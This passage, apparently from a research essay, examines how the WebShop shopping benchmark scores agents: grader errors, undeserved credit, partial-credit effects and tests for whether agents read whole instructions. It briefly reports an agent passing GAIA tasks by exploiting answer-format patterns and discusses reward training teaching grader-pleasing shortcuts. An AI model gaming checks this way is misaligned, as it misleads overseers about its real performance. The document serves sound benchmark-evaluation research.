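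This gives the rule a large share of its points. On an instruction like the one for the shower cap, it would average 0.67 for the attribute, 0 for the option and 0.86 for the price, so more than half of its points would come from the price, which it ignores.

Some of the prices are also doubtful. In logged WebShop purchases, a Samsung tablet, a loveseat and a pair of yoga shorts all cost exactly 100 dollars, which looks like a placeholder for missing prices. At that price, the tablet met a limit of 750 dollars, while a photographic backdrop exceeded a limit of 90.

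Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *ExpeL*, a paper on agents that learn from their own attempts, that the original environment drew item prices and price limits at random from a range, so they could differ between runs. They used the average value instead to make their experiments repeatable. In the original version, a purchase close to the limit could presumably pass in one run and fail in another.

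### The type factor

Without a check on product type, an agent could score highly for buying the wrong product. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which might both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in a pack of two. To tell such products apart, the grader compares the nouns in the titles of the purchased and target products. The overlap appears to be the share of nouns in the target's title that also occur in the purchased product's title.

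Zhao and colleagues give these rules for turning the overlap into a type factor:

| Overlap between the titles | Type factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| Above 0 but below 0.1 | 0.1 |
| From 0.1 to 0.2, if neither the query nor the category matches | 0.5 |
| Anything else | 1 |

The "query" here is apparently the search term Yao and colleagues used to collect the product from Amazon, not the one the agent types.

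The WebShop appendix gives a different rule for 0.5, which Yang repeats. Under this rule, the factor is 0.5 if the title overlap is above 0.2 and the product matches the target in both its broad and its detailed category. This must be a misprint, because the target itself meets these conditions, so nobody could earn more than 0.5 for buying it.

The logged purchases also contradict the appendix. One toothpaste with an overlap of 0.31 and matching categories received a factor of 1. The purchases do fit the rules that Zhao and colleagues give. For example, a box of protein bars received a factor of 0.5 when its overlap was 0.18 and neither its query nor its category matched the target's. A paper that reimplements the reward should therefore not copy the appendix's formula.

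Even with the right thresholds, shared nouns are a rough test of whether two products are the same kind of thing. Sellers fill their titles with extra words, so titles for similar products may have little in common. This probably lowered the reward for one human purchase that Yang prints. The instruction was for a "lead free bracelet birthday cake jar candle", and the shopper bought a birthday candle and received a reward of 0.03. With a realistic number of requirements, a nonzero reward that low is possible only with a factor of 0.1, so the grader seems to have treated the two candles as different kinds of product. Yang presents the case as an example of an impatient shopper, and the candle did miss other requirements, but most of the penalty came from the titles.

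The type factor can also be too generous. In one logged episode, the instruction asked for a lightweight Windows desktop PC for less than $180, and the buyer chose a portable external drive for $49.99. The titles overlapped by only 0.11, but the grader counted the categories as matching, so the factor stayed at 1. The drive failed the attribute check but passed the price check, so the reward was 0.5.

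Errors like the candle are probably rare among human shoppers. When the WebShop group manually rescored 100 purchases by average workers, the average type score rose from 92.9 to 93.8. A single purchase moving from 0.1 to 1 would account for the whole increase. For expert shoppers, the type score was 100 both times. The error rate may be different for agents, since they make other kinds of purchase, and the group did not manually rescore theirs.

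### How the task score and success rate diverge

The two published figures, task score and success rate, can differ because the reward gives partial credit. Suppose every instruction has three requirements and an agent always meets exactly two of them. Its task score is 67 and its success rate is zero. A second agent that earns full marks on 67% of instructions and nothing on the rest has the same task score but a success rate of 67%, and it is far more useful to a shopper who needs every requirement met.

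The published results lie between these extremes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LASER*, tested a shopping agent built on the language model GPT-4 that could go back and recover from a wrong choice. The table compares it with the shoppers in the WebShop paper. The last column gives the average reward on instructions where the shopper did not succeed, calculated from the other two columns as (M − S) / (1 − S), where M is the average reward and S is the success rate.

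| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Average reward without full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Agent trained to imitate people | 59.9 | 29.1% | 0.43 |
| The same agent, trained further on the reward | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| LASER | 75.6 | 50.0% | 0.51 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

An unsuccessful purchase earns about half the maximum reward on average. When Yao and colleagues trained an agent further on this reward, its task score rose by 2.5 points but its success rate fell slightly. Someone who saw only the task score would think the agent had improved at shopping.

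Even a success can be weak evidence of skill. The simple rule never clicks an option, so it can earn the full reward only on instructions that don't require one. Of the 100 consecutive training records described earlier, 21 had no option. If the test set is similar, the rule succeeds on nearly half of the instructions that don't require an option. Many of these instructions probably ask for only one attribute and a price limit.

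The success rate better measures whether the shopper gets everything on the record, but the grader's mistakes also affect it more. If the grader wrongly rejects one of three requirements, the purchase loses a third of its reward but counts as a failure in the success rate.

### Valid purchases that lose marks

The automatic score depends on matching the target's wording, so a purchase can suit the shopper and still lose points. To find out how much this matters, the WebShop group rescored 200 purchases by hand, 100 made by average crowd workers and 100 by experts. Yang reports that the scorers used the same formula and did not compare their scores with the automatic ones until they had finished.

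The main change was in what the scorers accepted as a match. A product described as "easy carry" earned the mark for "lightweight", and one with "organic" in its title could earn the mark for an "organic" option even if the page offered no such option. But they did not accept every close match. If the instruction required cyan and the shopper clicked blue on a page that also offered cyan, the purchase earned nothing for colour.

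Yang later wrote a second version of the automatic reward that also looks for synonyms and searches all of the product's text. The type factor and overall formula stayed the same.

| | Original reward | Second version | Manual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 81.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Experts, attributes | 78.1 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| Experts, options | 56.1 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| Average workers, overall | 74.9 or 72.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
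| Average workers, attributes | 71.7 | 74.1 | 75.3 |
| Average workers, options | 50.5 | 55.0 | 57.0 |

One cell has two figures because the sources disagree. The WebShop paper and the appendix of Yang's thesis give 74.9 for average workers under the original reward, but the thesis's main text gives 72.4. I think 72.4 fits the other results better, because the second version raised both the attribute and option scores, so the overall score could hardly have stayed at 74.9.

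The original reward underrated experts by 8.4 points, but average workers by only 1.4 or 3.9. Experts lost 21.9 points on attributes, and manual scoring restored 10.1 of them, so nearly half of the loss came from how the grader matched attributes. For average workers, manual scoring restored 3.6 of the 28.3 points lost. This is probably because careful shoppers more often find a suitable product that the seller describes in different words, while careless shoppers more often buy an unsuitable one.

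As a result, the automatic reward makes the gap between experts and average workers look smaller than it is. Experts led by 13.6 points when scored by hand, but by only 6.6 points under the automatic reward, or 9.1 using the lower figure for average workers. If the same holds for agents, the benchmark understates the progress of the better ones.

The automatic and manual scores correlated at 0.856 for average workers and 0.773 for experts. The correlation for experts may be lower partly because their scores were probably bunched near the top, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. For average workers, 87.0% of the automatic scores were within 10% of the manual ones.

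The second version closed about three quarters of the gap for experts. Yang attributes most of the remaining gap to numbers written in different ways, such as "three" and "3", and to words with several meanings, such as "blue", which can be a colour or a mood. The program may look up synonyms for the wrong meaning.

Yang gives average scores but not success rates, so the effect on success is uncertain, but it could be large. A rise of 8.4 points across 100 purchases equals 8.4 full rewards, or about 25 missed requirements worth a third of a reward each. If each was the only fault in its purchase, the experts' success rate would rise by about 25 percentage points. The rise would be smaller if some purchases gained credit for more than one requirement or had other faults.

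The LASER paper gives a more direct estimate for an agent. Ma and colleagues examined 30 of their agent's errors on WebShop's development set, a separate set of instructions for use while building an agent. In 9, they judged that the product met the instruction even though it had not earned full marks. One was a green table lamp for a living room that was within the budget but received 0.666. In 12 others, the search engine returned nothing suitable. In the remaining 9, the agent missed a detail. For example, it bought shoes in the right colour and size but without high heels.

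If 30% of the agent's failures on the test set were also acceptable, its success rate would be 65% rather than 50%. Ma and colleagues judged only 30 cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, which would put the corrected success rate between 58% and 74%. They were also judging their own agent, and they don't mention a second judge. Even a rise to 58% would be substantial, but the correction wouldn't show that the agent had overtaken the human experts, because their 59.6% would need correcting too.

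Ma and colleagues also ran the agent on the real Amazon site and scored its purchases by hand. It succeeded on 62.0% of 100 instructions, and they suggest that Amazon's better search engine explains the improvement. Switching from an automatic grader to a human one could also explain some of it. But hand scoring does not always raise the success rate. The WebShop group's reward-trained agent succeeded 25% of the time on Amazon, where it was scored manually, compared with 28.7% in WebShop.

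An agent that uses single-cue matching to recognise the target by its odd label, and then buys it, loses none of these marks, because the target always matches its own record. An agent that reads the whole instruction and picks an equally good alternative can lose marks for a synonym, a differently worded option or a title that shares few nouns with the target's. Strict grading therefore favours finding the target over satisfying the shopper, even if both agents have made a good purchase.

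### Credit for the wrong product

The WebShop group concluded from the manual scores that the automatic reward is "a reasonably close lower bound to the actual task performance", meaning that agents do at least as well as their scores indicate. The main evidence is that no purchase scored lower manually than automatically. Yang adds that the second version did not exceed the manual score on any of the 200 purchases.

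This result was almost inevitable because the manual scorers started from the automatic formula and added ways to earn marks. If they accept every match the program accepts, plus some synonyms, the manual score can't be lower than the automatic one. To find undeserved credit, they would have had to look for matches that the program should not have accepted, and the published rules don't include that check. If they had checked 200 purchases and found none, the share of purchases with undeserved credit would probably be below about 1.5%. Without that check, the study gives good evidence of missed credit but very little about undeserved credit.

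The logged purchases contain both kinds of error.

| Request | Purchase | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoride-free toothpaste under 40 dollars | Fluoride-free toothpaste at 9.22 dollars | 0.07 |
| High-quality, easy-to-apply 21 mm lashes | Lashes in a 21–26 mm set, with every requirement marked as met | 0.10 |
| Short-sleeved shirt in size 2x | Short-sleeved shirt in size xx-large | 0.67 |
| Medium T-shirt with long sleeves | Medium shirt with short sleeves | 1.00 |
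| Brown oxford shoes, size 11 x-wide | Brown oxford shoes, size 11 xx-wide | 1.00 |

This product would have satisfied a shopper who asked for fluoride-free toothpaste, but several small faults combined to cut its reward to 0.07. It met the attribute and the price limit but earned only two marks out of three because the record also required an option that the instruction didn't mention. Its title also shared only about one noun in 17 with the target's title, which reduced the type factor to 0.1.

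The last two rows are counterexamples to the lower bound, because both purchases earned full marks without matching the instruction, and the shopper would probably return them. The short-sleeved shirt may have earned its mark because its listing mentions long sleeves somewhere, or because the instruction's record leaves them out. For the shoes, the grader may treat two nearly identical labels as the same, or the worker may have written "x-wide" when the record said "xx-wide". These examples show that undeserved credit occurs, but a handful of chosen cases can't show how often.

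The two errors can be combined in a simple calculation. Let S be the published success rate, u the share of full-mark purchases that don't deserve it, and f the share of other purchases that do. Then

corrected success rate = S × (1 − u) + (1 − S) × f

The LASER agent's scored success rate (S) is 50%, and about 30% of its scored failures were really successes (f). If none of its scored successes were really failures (u = 0), the corrected success rate is about 65%. If 30% of them were (u = 0.3), the errors cancel and the rate stays at about 50%. Ma and colleagues checked only the scored failures, so u is unknown.

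Undeserved credit matters more as agents improve, because more of their purchases earn full marks. At a published success rate of 80%, an f of 0.3 adds 6 percentage points, while a u of only 0.1 removes 8. Even if the published rate is a close lower bound for the human shoppers of 2022, it might not be a lower bound for a much stronger agent, especially one that has learned from this reward which purchases score well.

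A reward that recognizes synonyms better may also increase u. The second version searches all of a product's text, so it could match "lightweight" where the word describes something other than the product, such as the cameras that work best with a tripod head. Yang checked 20 purchases by hand and found that synonyms and similar wording explained the higher scores, but the manual scores used for comparison were lenient in the same way.

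### What makes a product "easy to use"

Most people would agree on whether a purchase matches an option such as size 9. "Easy to use" is harder to judge because it could mean at least three things: that the shopper would find the product easy to use, that the seller says it is, or that the product's record has the tag. The grader checks the record, so credit for this attribute depends mostly on what the seller wrote. A fiddly hair clip gets credit if its listing includes the phrase, while a simple one may not if the seller thought its ease of use was too obvious to mention.

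Human shoppers followed the same standard. Their guide included a rule against using product photographs to decide whether an item matched. In one of the guide's examples, a product appears to be a pair of blue ankle socks, but its text doesn't include that description, so the better choice is another pair whose text does. This makes scores consistent, but a purchase counts as "correct" because the right words are on the product's page.

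The manual scores have the same problem, because the scorers also judged the text and nobody in the study tried the products. Their rule that "easy carry" can stand in for "lightweight" is debatable too. A heavy suitcase with good wheels and a handle may be easy to carry around an airport, but it would disappoint a shopper who asked for a lightweight one. The manual score of 89.9 for experts therefore reflects a more lenient reading of the listings.

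One solution is to state that the task is to find a product whose listing says it is easy to use. Word matching would then be correct by definition, except when a listing uses a synonym, and the test would measure how well an agent reads sellers' claims. Another is to show several people the same products and count the attribute only where most of them agree. This would cost more, and people might never agree on some phrases. A checklist or a language model could replace the word matching, as in some newer benchmarks, but it would still need a definition of "easy to use".

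Dropping generic attributes from the score would be simpler. In the shower cap example, a cap with the right pattern but no "high quality" tag would then earn 1.0 instead of 0.67, which seems fairer to the agent and the shopper. But this would leave only the product type, pattern and price as requirements, and an agent could earn full marks by searching for the nautical dog pattern.

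## What agents get wrong, and how to test whether they used the whole instruction

When Yao and colleagues broke down the scores of the 2022 agents by component, options were the weakest part by a wide margin. An agent that recognises the target by its option label should score well on options.

### The 2022 component scores

The table compares the simple rule, which buys the first search result, with the agent trained to imitate human shoppers. It also includes a trial on the real Amazon site, where the group scored purchases for 100 test instructions by hand.

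| Shopper and site | Attributes | Options | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, WebShop | 66.6 | 0 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| Imitation agent, WebShop | 69.3 | 45.2 | 86.4 | 84.0 |
| Simple rule, Amazon | 45.6 | 38.0 | 66.2 | 90.0 |
| Imitation agent, Amazon | 60.7 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 96.0 |
| Human shoppers, Amazon | 86.2 | 76.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

In WebShop, human experts scored 73.9 on options, nearly 29 points more than the imitation agent. They also beat it on the other three components, but by smaller margins.

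The imitation agent consists of two language models. One learned to write search queries from 1,421 human examples, and the other learned which button to click from 9,558 human clicks. With this training, the agent scored 45.2 points higher than the simple rule on options but only 2.7 points higher on attributes. The rule reads no product pages, yet it earned 96% as much attribute credit as the agent, so a high attribute score in WebShop is weak evidence that an agent checks attributes. The rule also did about as well as the agent on eBay (62.3 against 60.2), but it was 15 points behind on Amazon.

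The low option score makes it unlikely that these agents mostly exploited options, but they may have done so on some instructions. If a third of the instructions had a distinctive option, an agent that always got those options right would need to average only about 18 on the rest to reach 45.2. Yao and colleagues do not report scores by how distinctive the option is.

An agent can also use an option's wording in its search and then not click the option, as happened with the "gingko light" pillow cover. On Amazon, the rule scored 38.0 on options even though it chose none. Amazon may have opened the version of the product that best matched the query, or the human scorers may have accepted options named in the title.

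Some agents also miscopied the instruction. Given a request for 66-inch blackout shades, one searched for "65 inches in width", so the distinctive size didn't help its search. It then bought a product without choosing any options and scored 0.2. This agent had extra training on the reward, but it used the same query writer as the imitation agent.

The imitation agent didn't compare many products either. It opened at least one product on every task and 1.6 on average, so it opened no more than two on at least 70% of tasks. However, an agent can check one product thoroughly and buy it without comparing it with others.

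### Failures in newer agents

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 describe how agents built on larger language models fail on WebShop. Product options, such as size, are still a common problem. *HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that plans purchases using examples of earlier successes. The better of the agent's two versions succeeded on 40% of 200 test instructions. In one failure, the shopper wanted a "6.76 fl oz" product, but the agent bought the default version without selecting the size.

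*SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors on another set of 200 tasks. Its agents, which reuse written procedures called skills, often searched, browsed and bought in the right order but chose the wrong size, colour or quantity. Neither paper counts these errors, so it isn't clear how common they were.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give figures in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* for their agent, which uses gpt-4.1-mini and a library of notes from earlier tasks. It failed 62 of 100 tasks at the stage they analysed. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

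| Failure | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly correct product, but some requirements missed | 50% | 31 |
| Ran out of steps | 27% | 17 |
| Wrong category of product | 15% | 9 |
| Right category, but few requirements met | 8% | 5 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the largest group of failures to wrong sizes, colours and quantities. One of their examples suggests that generic attributes, such as comfort, may also play a part. The request was for grey mules or clogs for "day comfort" under 100 dollars. A version of the agent with fewer notes bought a grey pair within the budget and scored 0.67, losing the remaining marks on comfort. The full version bought a different pair, which the listing described as comfortable, and scored 1.0.

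In a fourth analysis, *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures on 100 WebShop tasks into four groups: the wrong product (46%), endless page turning (21%), colour matching (17%) and unchecked attributes (17%). The paper doesn't give the number of failures. The smallest total that produces these percentages is 24, which is also how many tasks the best agent failed at its peak, so the sample may be very small.

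The colour errors in *HarnessX* include treating "wine" and "red" as incompatible. Here the agent read the colour too literally, which is a different fault from ignoring it. At first, agents mostly failed by getting stuck searching and turning pages. After the group revised the harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model), poor product choices became the main problem. The failure percentages therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

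Li and colleagues give the most direct mention of anything like single-cue matching. They report that agents sometimes relied too much on "surface cues", such as a colour or words in the title, and bought products without reading the details, so they missed requirements such as "lace closure" and "water resistance". This shows that agents ignore parts of a request, but a colour is rarely distinctive enough to identify the target. The agents may also have chosen hastily because they were told in the prompt that they couldn't turn to the next page of results and had to find a suitable product on the first.

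Xiong and colleagues describe almost the opposite problem. Their method turns past experience into general strategies, and in doing so can drop rare but essential words from the request. The agent then finds a similar product that misses a requirement, as we would expect with a search engine that gives rare words the most weight. This suggests that agents need those words, but not that they ignore the others.

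### Why failures reveal little about successes

An agent that relies on a single cue fails mainly when the instruction has no distinctive phrase, so most of the evidence of how it works is in its successes, which a failure analysis leaves out.

Suppose 40 of 100 instructions contain a phrase that nearly identifies the target. A single-cue agent succeeds on 36 of these, but on only 12 of the other 60. The distinctive phrases therefore appear in 36 of its 48 successes but only 4 of its 52 failures. Someone reading the failures would find wrong sizes and unchecked attributes, like those in the four papers. A careful agent that often clicked the wrong button could fail in similar ways.

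Sometimes an agent fails because it checks a product's details. Zhu and colleagues print a request for yellow, machine-washable pillow covers from the brand Batmerry. All five versions of their agent opened the right product after one search, probably helped by the brand name. Four of them then opened the Features tab, tried to buy from there, which the shop doesn't allow, and ran out of steps. One of the four, according to its log, was using the tab to confirm that the covers were machine washable, and it scored zero. An agent that trusted the brand name, chose the right options and skipped the check would have received full marks.

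Reading the logs of successful runs helps more. *HarnessX* changed an agent's harness for GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and the agent's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. This looked like ordinary progress until the logs showed that the agent had passed some of the new tasks by exploiting patterns in the answer format, without finding the information.

Logs show which pages a shopping agent opened, but not which words in the instruction determined its purchase. An agent can write that it is checking for "machine washable" and then buy the product whether or not the page includes that phrase. To find out whether the phrase affects the purchase, researchers have to change the instruction or the shop and see if the agent buys something different.

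### Removing part of the instruction

The simplest test is to delete one requirement and run the agent again. If it still buys the same pillow cover without "machine washable" in the request, it may have ignored the phrase the first time, or the phrase may have been redundant. When only one product has the requested option label, that product is the right choice with or without the attribute, so the test can't distinguish an agent that read the phrase from one that skipped it.

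Removing a requirement from the instruction is a more informative test when many products meet the rest of the request but not that requirement. Suppose the request is for a black, machine-washable cover, and many black covers can't go in the machine. Without the washing requirement, a careful agent should sometimes buy one of those. If removing the requirement almost never changes an agent's choice, the agent probably wasn't using it.

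The researcher also needs to run the original instruction twice, because an agent may buy different products when given the same instruction. Xiong and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero, but their average WebShop reward still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs, in which they also varied the task order. A changed purchase after a deletion is evidence that the agent used the deleted words only if purchases change less often when the instruction stays the same.

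Deleting a phrase from the instruction to test whether the agent used it can also mislead, because the deletion usually changes the search query and therefore the results. Even an agent that always buys the first result may then switch products. Researchers can avoid this by giving the agent the same page of results with and without the phrase.

Deleting the option is a more informative test if we look at the attribute score instead of the total. Every agent will lose option marks, because the grader still checks for a choice that is no longer in the text. A careful agent should still find a product with the right attributes. A single-cue agent got those attributes only because the option phrase led it to the target product. Without that phrase, its attribute score should fall towards that of a buyer who checks nothing, which was 66.6 for the simple rule.

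Some of that fall could come from the grader. Without the option, agents will more often buy something other than the target, and the grader may miss a suitable attribute that is worded differently. Careful human shoppers could do the same shortened tasks to show how much this matters. If their attribute scores stay high while the agent's score drops, the grader is unlikely to be the main cause.

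A partial-input test removes more of the text. One version might keep only the product type and the option, another the type and the attributes, and a third the type alone. If agents succeed nearly as often with the type and option as with the whole instruction, the attributes and price limit add little to the success rate. The type-only version shows how many tasks accept almost any product of that type.

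This idea is older than shopping agents. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, researchers found that programs could often answer correctly after seeing only the second sentence. The same kind of test showed that a player can win ALFWorld using only the list of available actions.

A good result on partial input shows that a shortcut would work, but not that agents take it when they have the whole instruction. Agents may treat a shortened request differently. An agent asked only for a curtain in "lemon2lop5557" might reasonably assume that it should look up a product code, but it might check the other details if the request included a full description.

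### Changing which product is right

A contrast test changes one requirement in an instruction and keeps the rest, so that a different product becomes the right one. For example, two pillow covers might have the same pattern and size, but one is cotton and the other polyester. The agent gets one request for the cotton cover and another, otherwise identical, for the polyester cover. If the agent relies only on the pattern, it will tend to buy the same cover both times.

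Researchers should score the two requests as a pair. An agent that always buys the cotton cover gets half of the requests right but never a whole pair. An agent that picks a cover at random also gets half of the requests right on average, but only a quarter of the pairs. An agent that uses the material named in the request should get both right.

Here too, the search engine may rank the cotton cover first when the query contains "cotton", and an agent that buys the first result would then pass without checking anything. Showing the same results for both requests, in random order, prevents this. The researcher also has to update the grader's record for each request and confirm that only one of the two covers satisfies the request.

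The existing catalogue has no contrasting product for the most over-specific options. If only one curtain has the label "lemon2lop5557", changing the material in the request leaves no product that fits. The researcher has to add one by copying the target's listing and changing a single fact. The copy has the same option label, so the label alone no longer identifies the target.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher picks 200 requests for machine-washable products with very distinctive options. For each target product, the researcher adds a copy that is identical except that its description says "dry clean only". The copy appears above the target in half of the searches and below it in the other half.

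| Shop | Purchase | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Target | 160 | 160 |
| Original | Something else, or nothing | 40 | 40 |
| With the copy added | Target | 150 | 84 |
| With the copy added | Copy | 10 | 76 |
| With the copy added | Something else, or nothing | 40 | 40 |

Both agents succeed on 80% of the original tasks, so the usual score doesn't distinguish them. When the copy is in the shop, A still succeeds on 75%, but B drops to 42%.

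We can also estimate how often each agent ignored the washing requirement. An agent that ignores it has no reason to prefer the target, so it should buy the copy about half the time. Each purchase of a copy therefore stands for about two purchases made without using the requirement. If c is the number of copies bought and t is the number of targets, then

share that ignored the requirement = 2c / (c + t)

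This gives 20/160, or 12.5%, for agent A and 152/160, or 95%, for agent B. With samples of this size, the true figures could plausibly be from 5% to 20% for A and 80% to 100% for B.

The random order matters because the target's listing contains "machine washable" and the copy's doesn't. If the agent includes those words in its query, the search engine will normally rank the target higher, and an agent that buys the first result will look careful. The researcher should also run a version in which the added copy meets every requirement. If an agent then buys either product much less often than it bought the target in the original shop, near-duplicates are confusing it for some reason other than an overlooked requirement.

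Generic attributes are the hardest to test this way. A shower cap doesn't become low quality when "high quality" is deleted from its listing, so an agent that buys the copy hasn't clearly made a mistake. The method works for definite requirements, such as a material, a price limit or washing instructions. It can show whether an agent stops checking once it has found a distinctive option, but not how well it handles generic attributes like "easy to use".

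Agent B may also have processed the washing requirement but not opened the description, where the two products differ. The researcher could check this by putting "dry clean only" in the copy's title and repeating the test. If B then stops buying the copy, it is reading the whole instruction but not the product pages. If it still buys the copy about half the time, it is probably not using the requirement.

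## What training on the reward teaches, and which version of the test is used

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. A training program then adjusts the agent to make the actions in its higher-reward attempts more likely. WebShop gives a reward only at purchase and allows partial credit, so an agent does fairly well by quickly buying something plausible, and gets nothing if it runs out of steps while still comparing products.

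### What the first agents learned

Yao and colleagues took the agent that imitates human shoppers and trained it further on the reward. It then made fewer searches, opened fewer products, and took an average of 4.8 steps per episode, down from 9.4. Its attribute, type and price scores rose, but its option score fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Its success rate hardly changed, going from 29.1% to 28.7%, a difference of two instructions in 500.

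The group also ran both agents on Amazon and eBay, with 100 instructions per site, and the same pattern appeared.

| Site and agent | Attributes | Options | Type | Price | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, imitation only | 60.7 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 96.0 | 27% |
| Amazon, after reward training | 71.6 | 47.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 | 25% |
| eBay, imitation only | 60.2 | 52.3 | 85.1 | 96.9 | 21% |
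| eBay, after reward training | 69.1 | 39.5 | 91.7 | 97.0 | 21% |

People scored these purchases by hand, so the automatic grader's strict matching can't be the reason for the lower option scores.

If the training had taught the agent to recognise products by unusual option labels, its option score should have risen. But this training could hardly have taught that, because the agent could only choose among ten queries proposed by a separate model, which was not trained further. Yao and colleagues kept that model fixed because reward training can degrade a model's language. Newer methods often train one language model that both writes the queries and picks the buttons. If such an agent happens to find the right curtain by searching for "lemon2lop5557", it can learn to search for strings like that and leave out the rest of the request.

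### When buying early pays

Suppose the agent has found a product that would earn 0.67, because it meets two of three requirements. If the agent searches on, it has a chance q of finding and buying a perfect product, and a chance s of running out of steps. Otherwise it comes back and buys the first product. Then

value of searching on = q × 1 + s × 0 + (1 − q − s) × 0.67

Searching on has a higher expected score than buying the 0.67 product only if q, the chance of finding a perfect product, is more than twice s, the chance of running out of steps. If q is 15% and s is 10%, searching on has an expected score of 0.65, so the agent should buy now. The case for stopping is stronger when the first product is better. If it scores 0.8, q has to be more than four times s to justify searching on.

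Many training methods also discount later rewards, which favours quick purchases even when the agent is unlikely to run out of steps. Yao and colleagues include a discount factor in their formula but don't give its value in the main text. If each extra step multiplies the reward by 0.95 and the search takes five more steps, the agent needs about a 58% chance of finding a perfect product to make searching worthwhile.

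This explains the shorter searches, but not the lower option score. Choosing an option takes one click on a page the agent already has open. The imitation agent got about 45% of options right. At that accuracy, clicking an option that accounts for a third of the reward would add about 0.15 on average, while the delay would subtract about 0.04. An agent that was good at maximising its reward would have clicked more options.

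Yao and colleagues blame a poor balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows, and suggest a bonus for exploring. Another possible cause is that simple training methods don't identify which actions in an episode earned the reward. If a hasty purchase made without selecting options earns 0.67, training may strengthen the habit of skipping them.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of this kind of mistake in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The shopper asked for the colour "Zest" and the size 5X, and the agent had already clicked the colour. In one attempt it then clicked 5X but failed later. In another it clicked "Zest" again and eventually succeeded. GiGPO, an earlier training method that judges each action partly by how its own attempt ended, favoured the useless second click on "Zest" over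 the click on 5X. The paper's method, ConCal, also uses the outcomes of other attempts that went through the same step, and it favoured the click on 5X.

### Shorter episodes with more successes

Short episodes can also be a sign of skill. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents ROLL, a software library for this kind of training, and tests it on WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The success rate rose from 37% to over 85% on both the training and validation tasks, while the average episode fell from over seven actions to about four. The 2022 agent's episodes also became about half as long, but it didn't succeed more often.

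Four actions are just enough to search, open a product, click one option and buy. Reading the description takes two more clicks, one to open it and one to return. ROLL's agent averages four actions, so it can't have read a description on more than about half its tasks, and probably did so on far fewer. For most of its successful purchases, it must therefore have relied on the results list and the main product page, which show the title, price and options.

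This fits single-cue matching, but it also fits an agent that reads the whole request and compares it carefully with the title. It does show that an agent can usually get full marks without looking at the pages where sellers put the details.

### Paying only for a perfect purchase

Several newer methods give no partial credit during training. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 10 for a purchase that meets every requirement and 0 for anything else, with a small penalty for badly formatted actions. It calculates the partial-credit score only for reporting. ConCal uses the same 10-or-0 rule.

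Both methods build on GRPO, which has the agent attempt each task several times, eight in this case. Training makes the actions in attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the actions in the other attempts less likely. Suppose one attempt ends in a perfect purchase, five end in purchases worth 0.67, and two run out of steps. The table shows how far each attempt is from the average under the two rules, with a perfect purchase counted as 1.

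| Attempts | Reward with partial credit | Compared with average | All-or-nothing reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect purchase | 1.00 | +0.46 | 1 | +0.88 |
| Five near misses | 0.67 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Two with no purchase | 0 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.13 |

Training with partial credit reinforces near misses as well as the perfect purchase, even though one attempt showed that a perfect product was available. Training with the all-or-nothing rule reinforces only the perfect purchase. This rule also changes the earlier calculation, because an imperfect product now gets no reward, so it is worth continuing to search if there is any chance of finding a perfect one.

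The disadvantage is that the agent learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, since they all receive the same reward. Li and colleagues deal with this by having a second trained model, the teacher, take over from a point the agent had reached. If the teacher succeeds, they look for the earliest point from which the agent could have finished the task itself. They then train the agent on the teacher's steps up to that point and on its own steps afterwards.

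This rarely worked on WebShop. Li and colleagues tried it on 150 groups of failed attempts while training a 7B agent. The teacher succeeded on 29, and only 10 produced usable examples. The agent's success rate was still 79.69%, compared with 71.61% for ordinary GRPO. Both figures are averages of three runs that varied by several points, so it is hard to say how much of this gain came from the ten examples.

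In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to simulate the shop. The model wrote each new page and gave an all-or-nothing reward based on whether it judged that the agent had succeeded. A 7B agent trained only in this simulation succeeded on 68.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1% for one trained on 80,000 steps in WebShop itself. This suggests that much of what agents learn is a general routine for shopping rather than facts about particular products. However, the simulator learned from recorded interactions, so it may have passed on some of WebShop's quirks.

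### What the stricter reward leaves unchanged

All-or-nothing training still gives full reward when the agent finds the target from one cue, because the target always matches its own record. The stricter rule may even make this shortcut more attractive. If the grader misses a synonym, the reward for an equally good product might fall from 1 to 0.67 with partial credit, but it falls to 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, so the agent has more reason to look for the exact target. Undeserved full marks also do more harm, because training treats those purchases as complete successes.

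Discounting also discourages the agent from checking details. ConCal uses a factor of 0.95 per step when it compares individual actions. Opening the description and returning takes two steps, which multiplies the later reward by about 0.90. In this part of the training signal, checking increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 11% in relative terms. If buying on one cue already works 95% of the time, no check can raise the chance of success that much. The other part of the signal compares whole episodes without a discount, so it doesn't penalise checking, but it rewards checking only when that leads to more successes.

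### Several tests called WebShop

ROLL's curve for Qwen2.5-7B starts at 37% success, but the ConCal paper reports 7.8% for the same model before any training. Nobody has explained this gap, but differences in the prompt, the step limit and the tasks could all contribute to it. Papers that report a "WebShop" result have used quite different tests.

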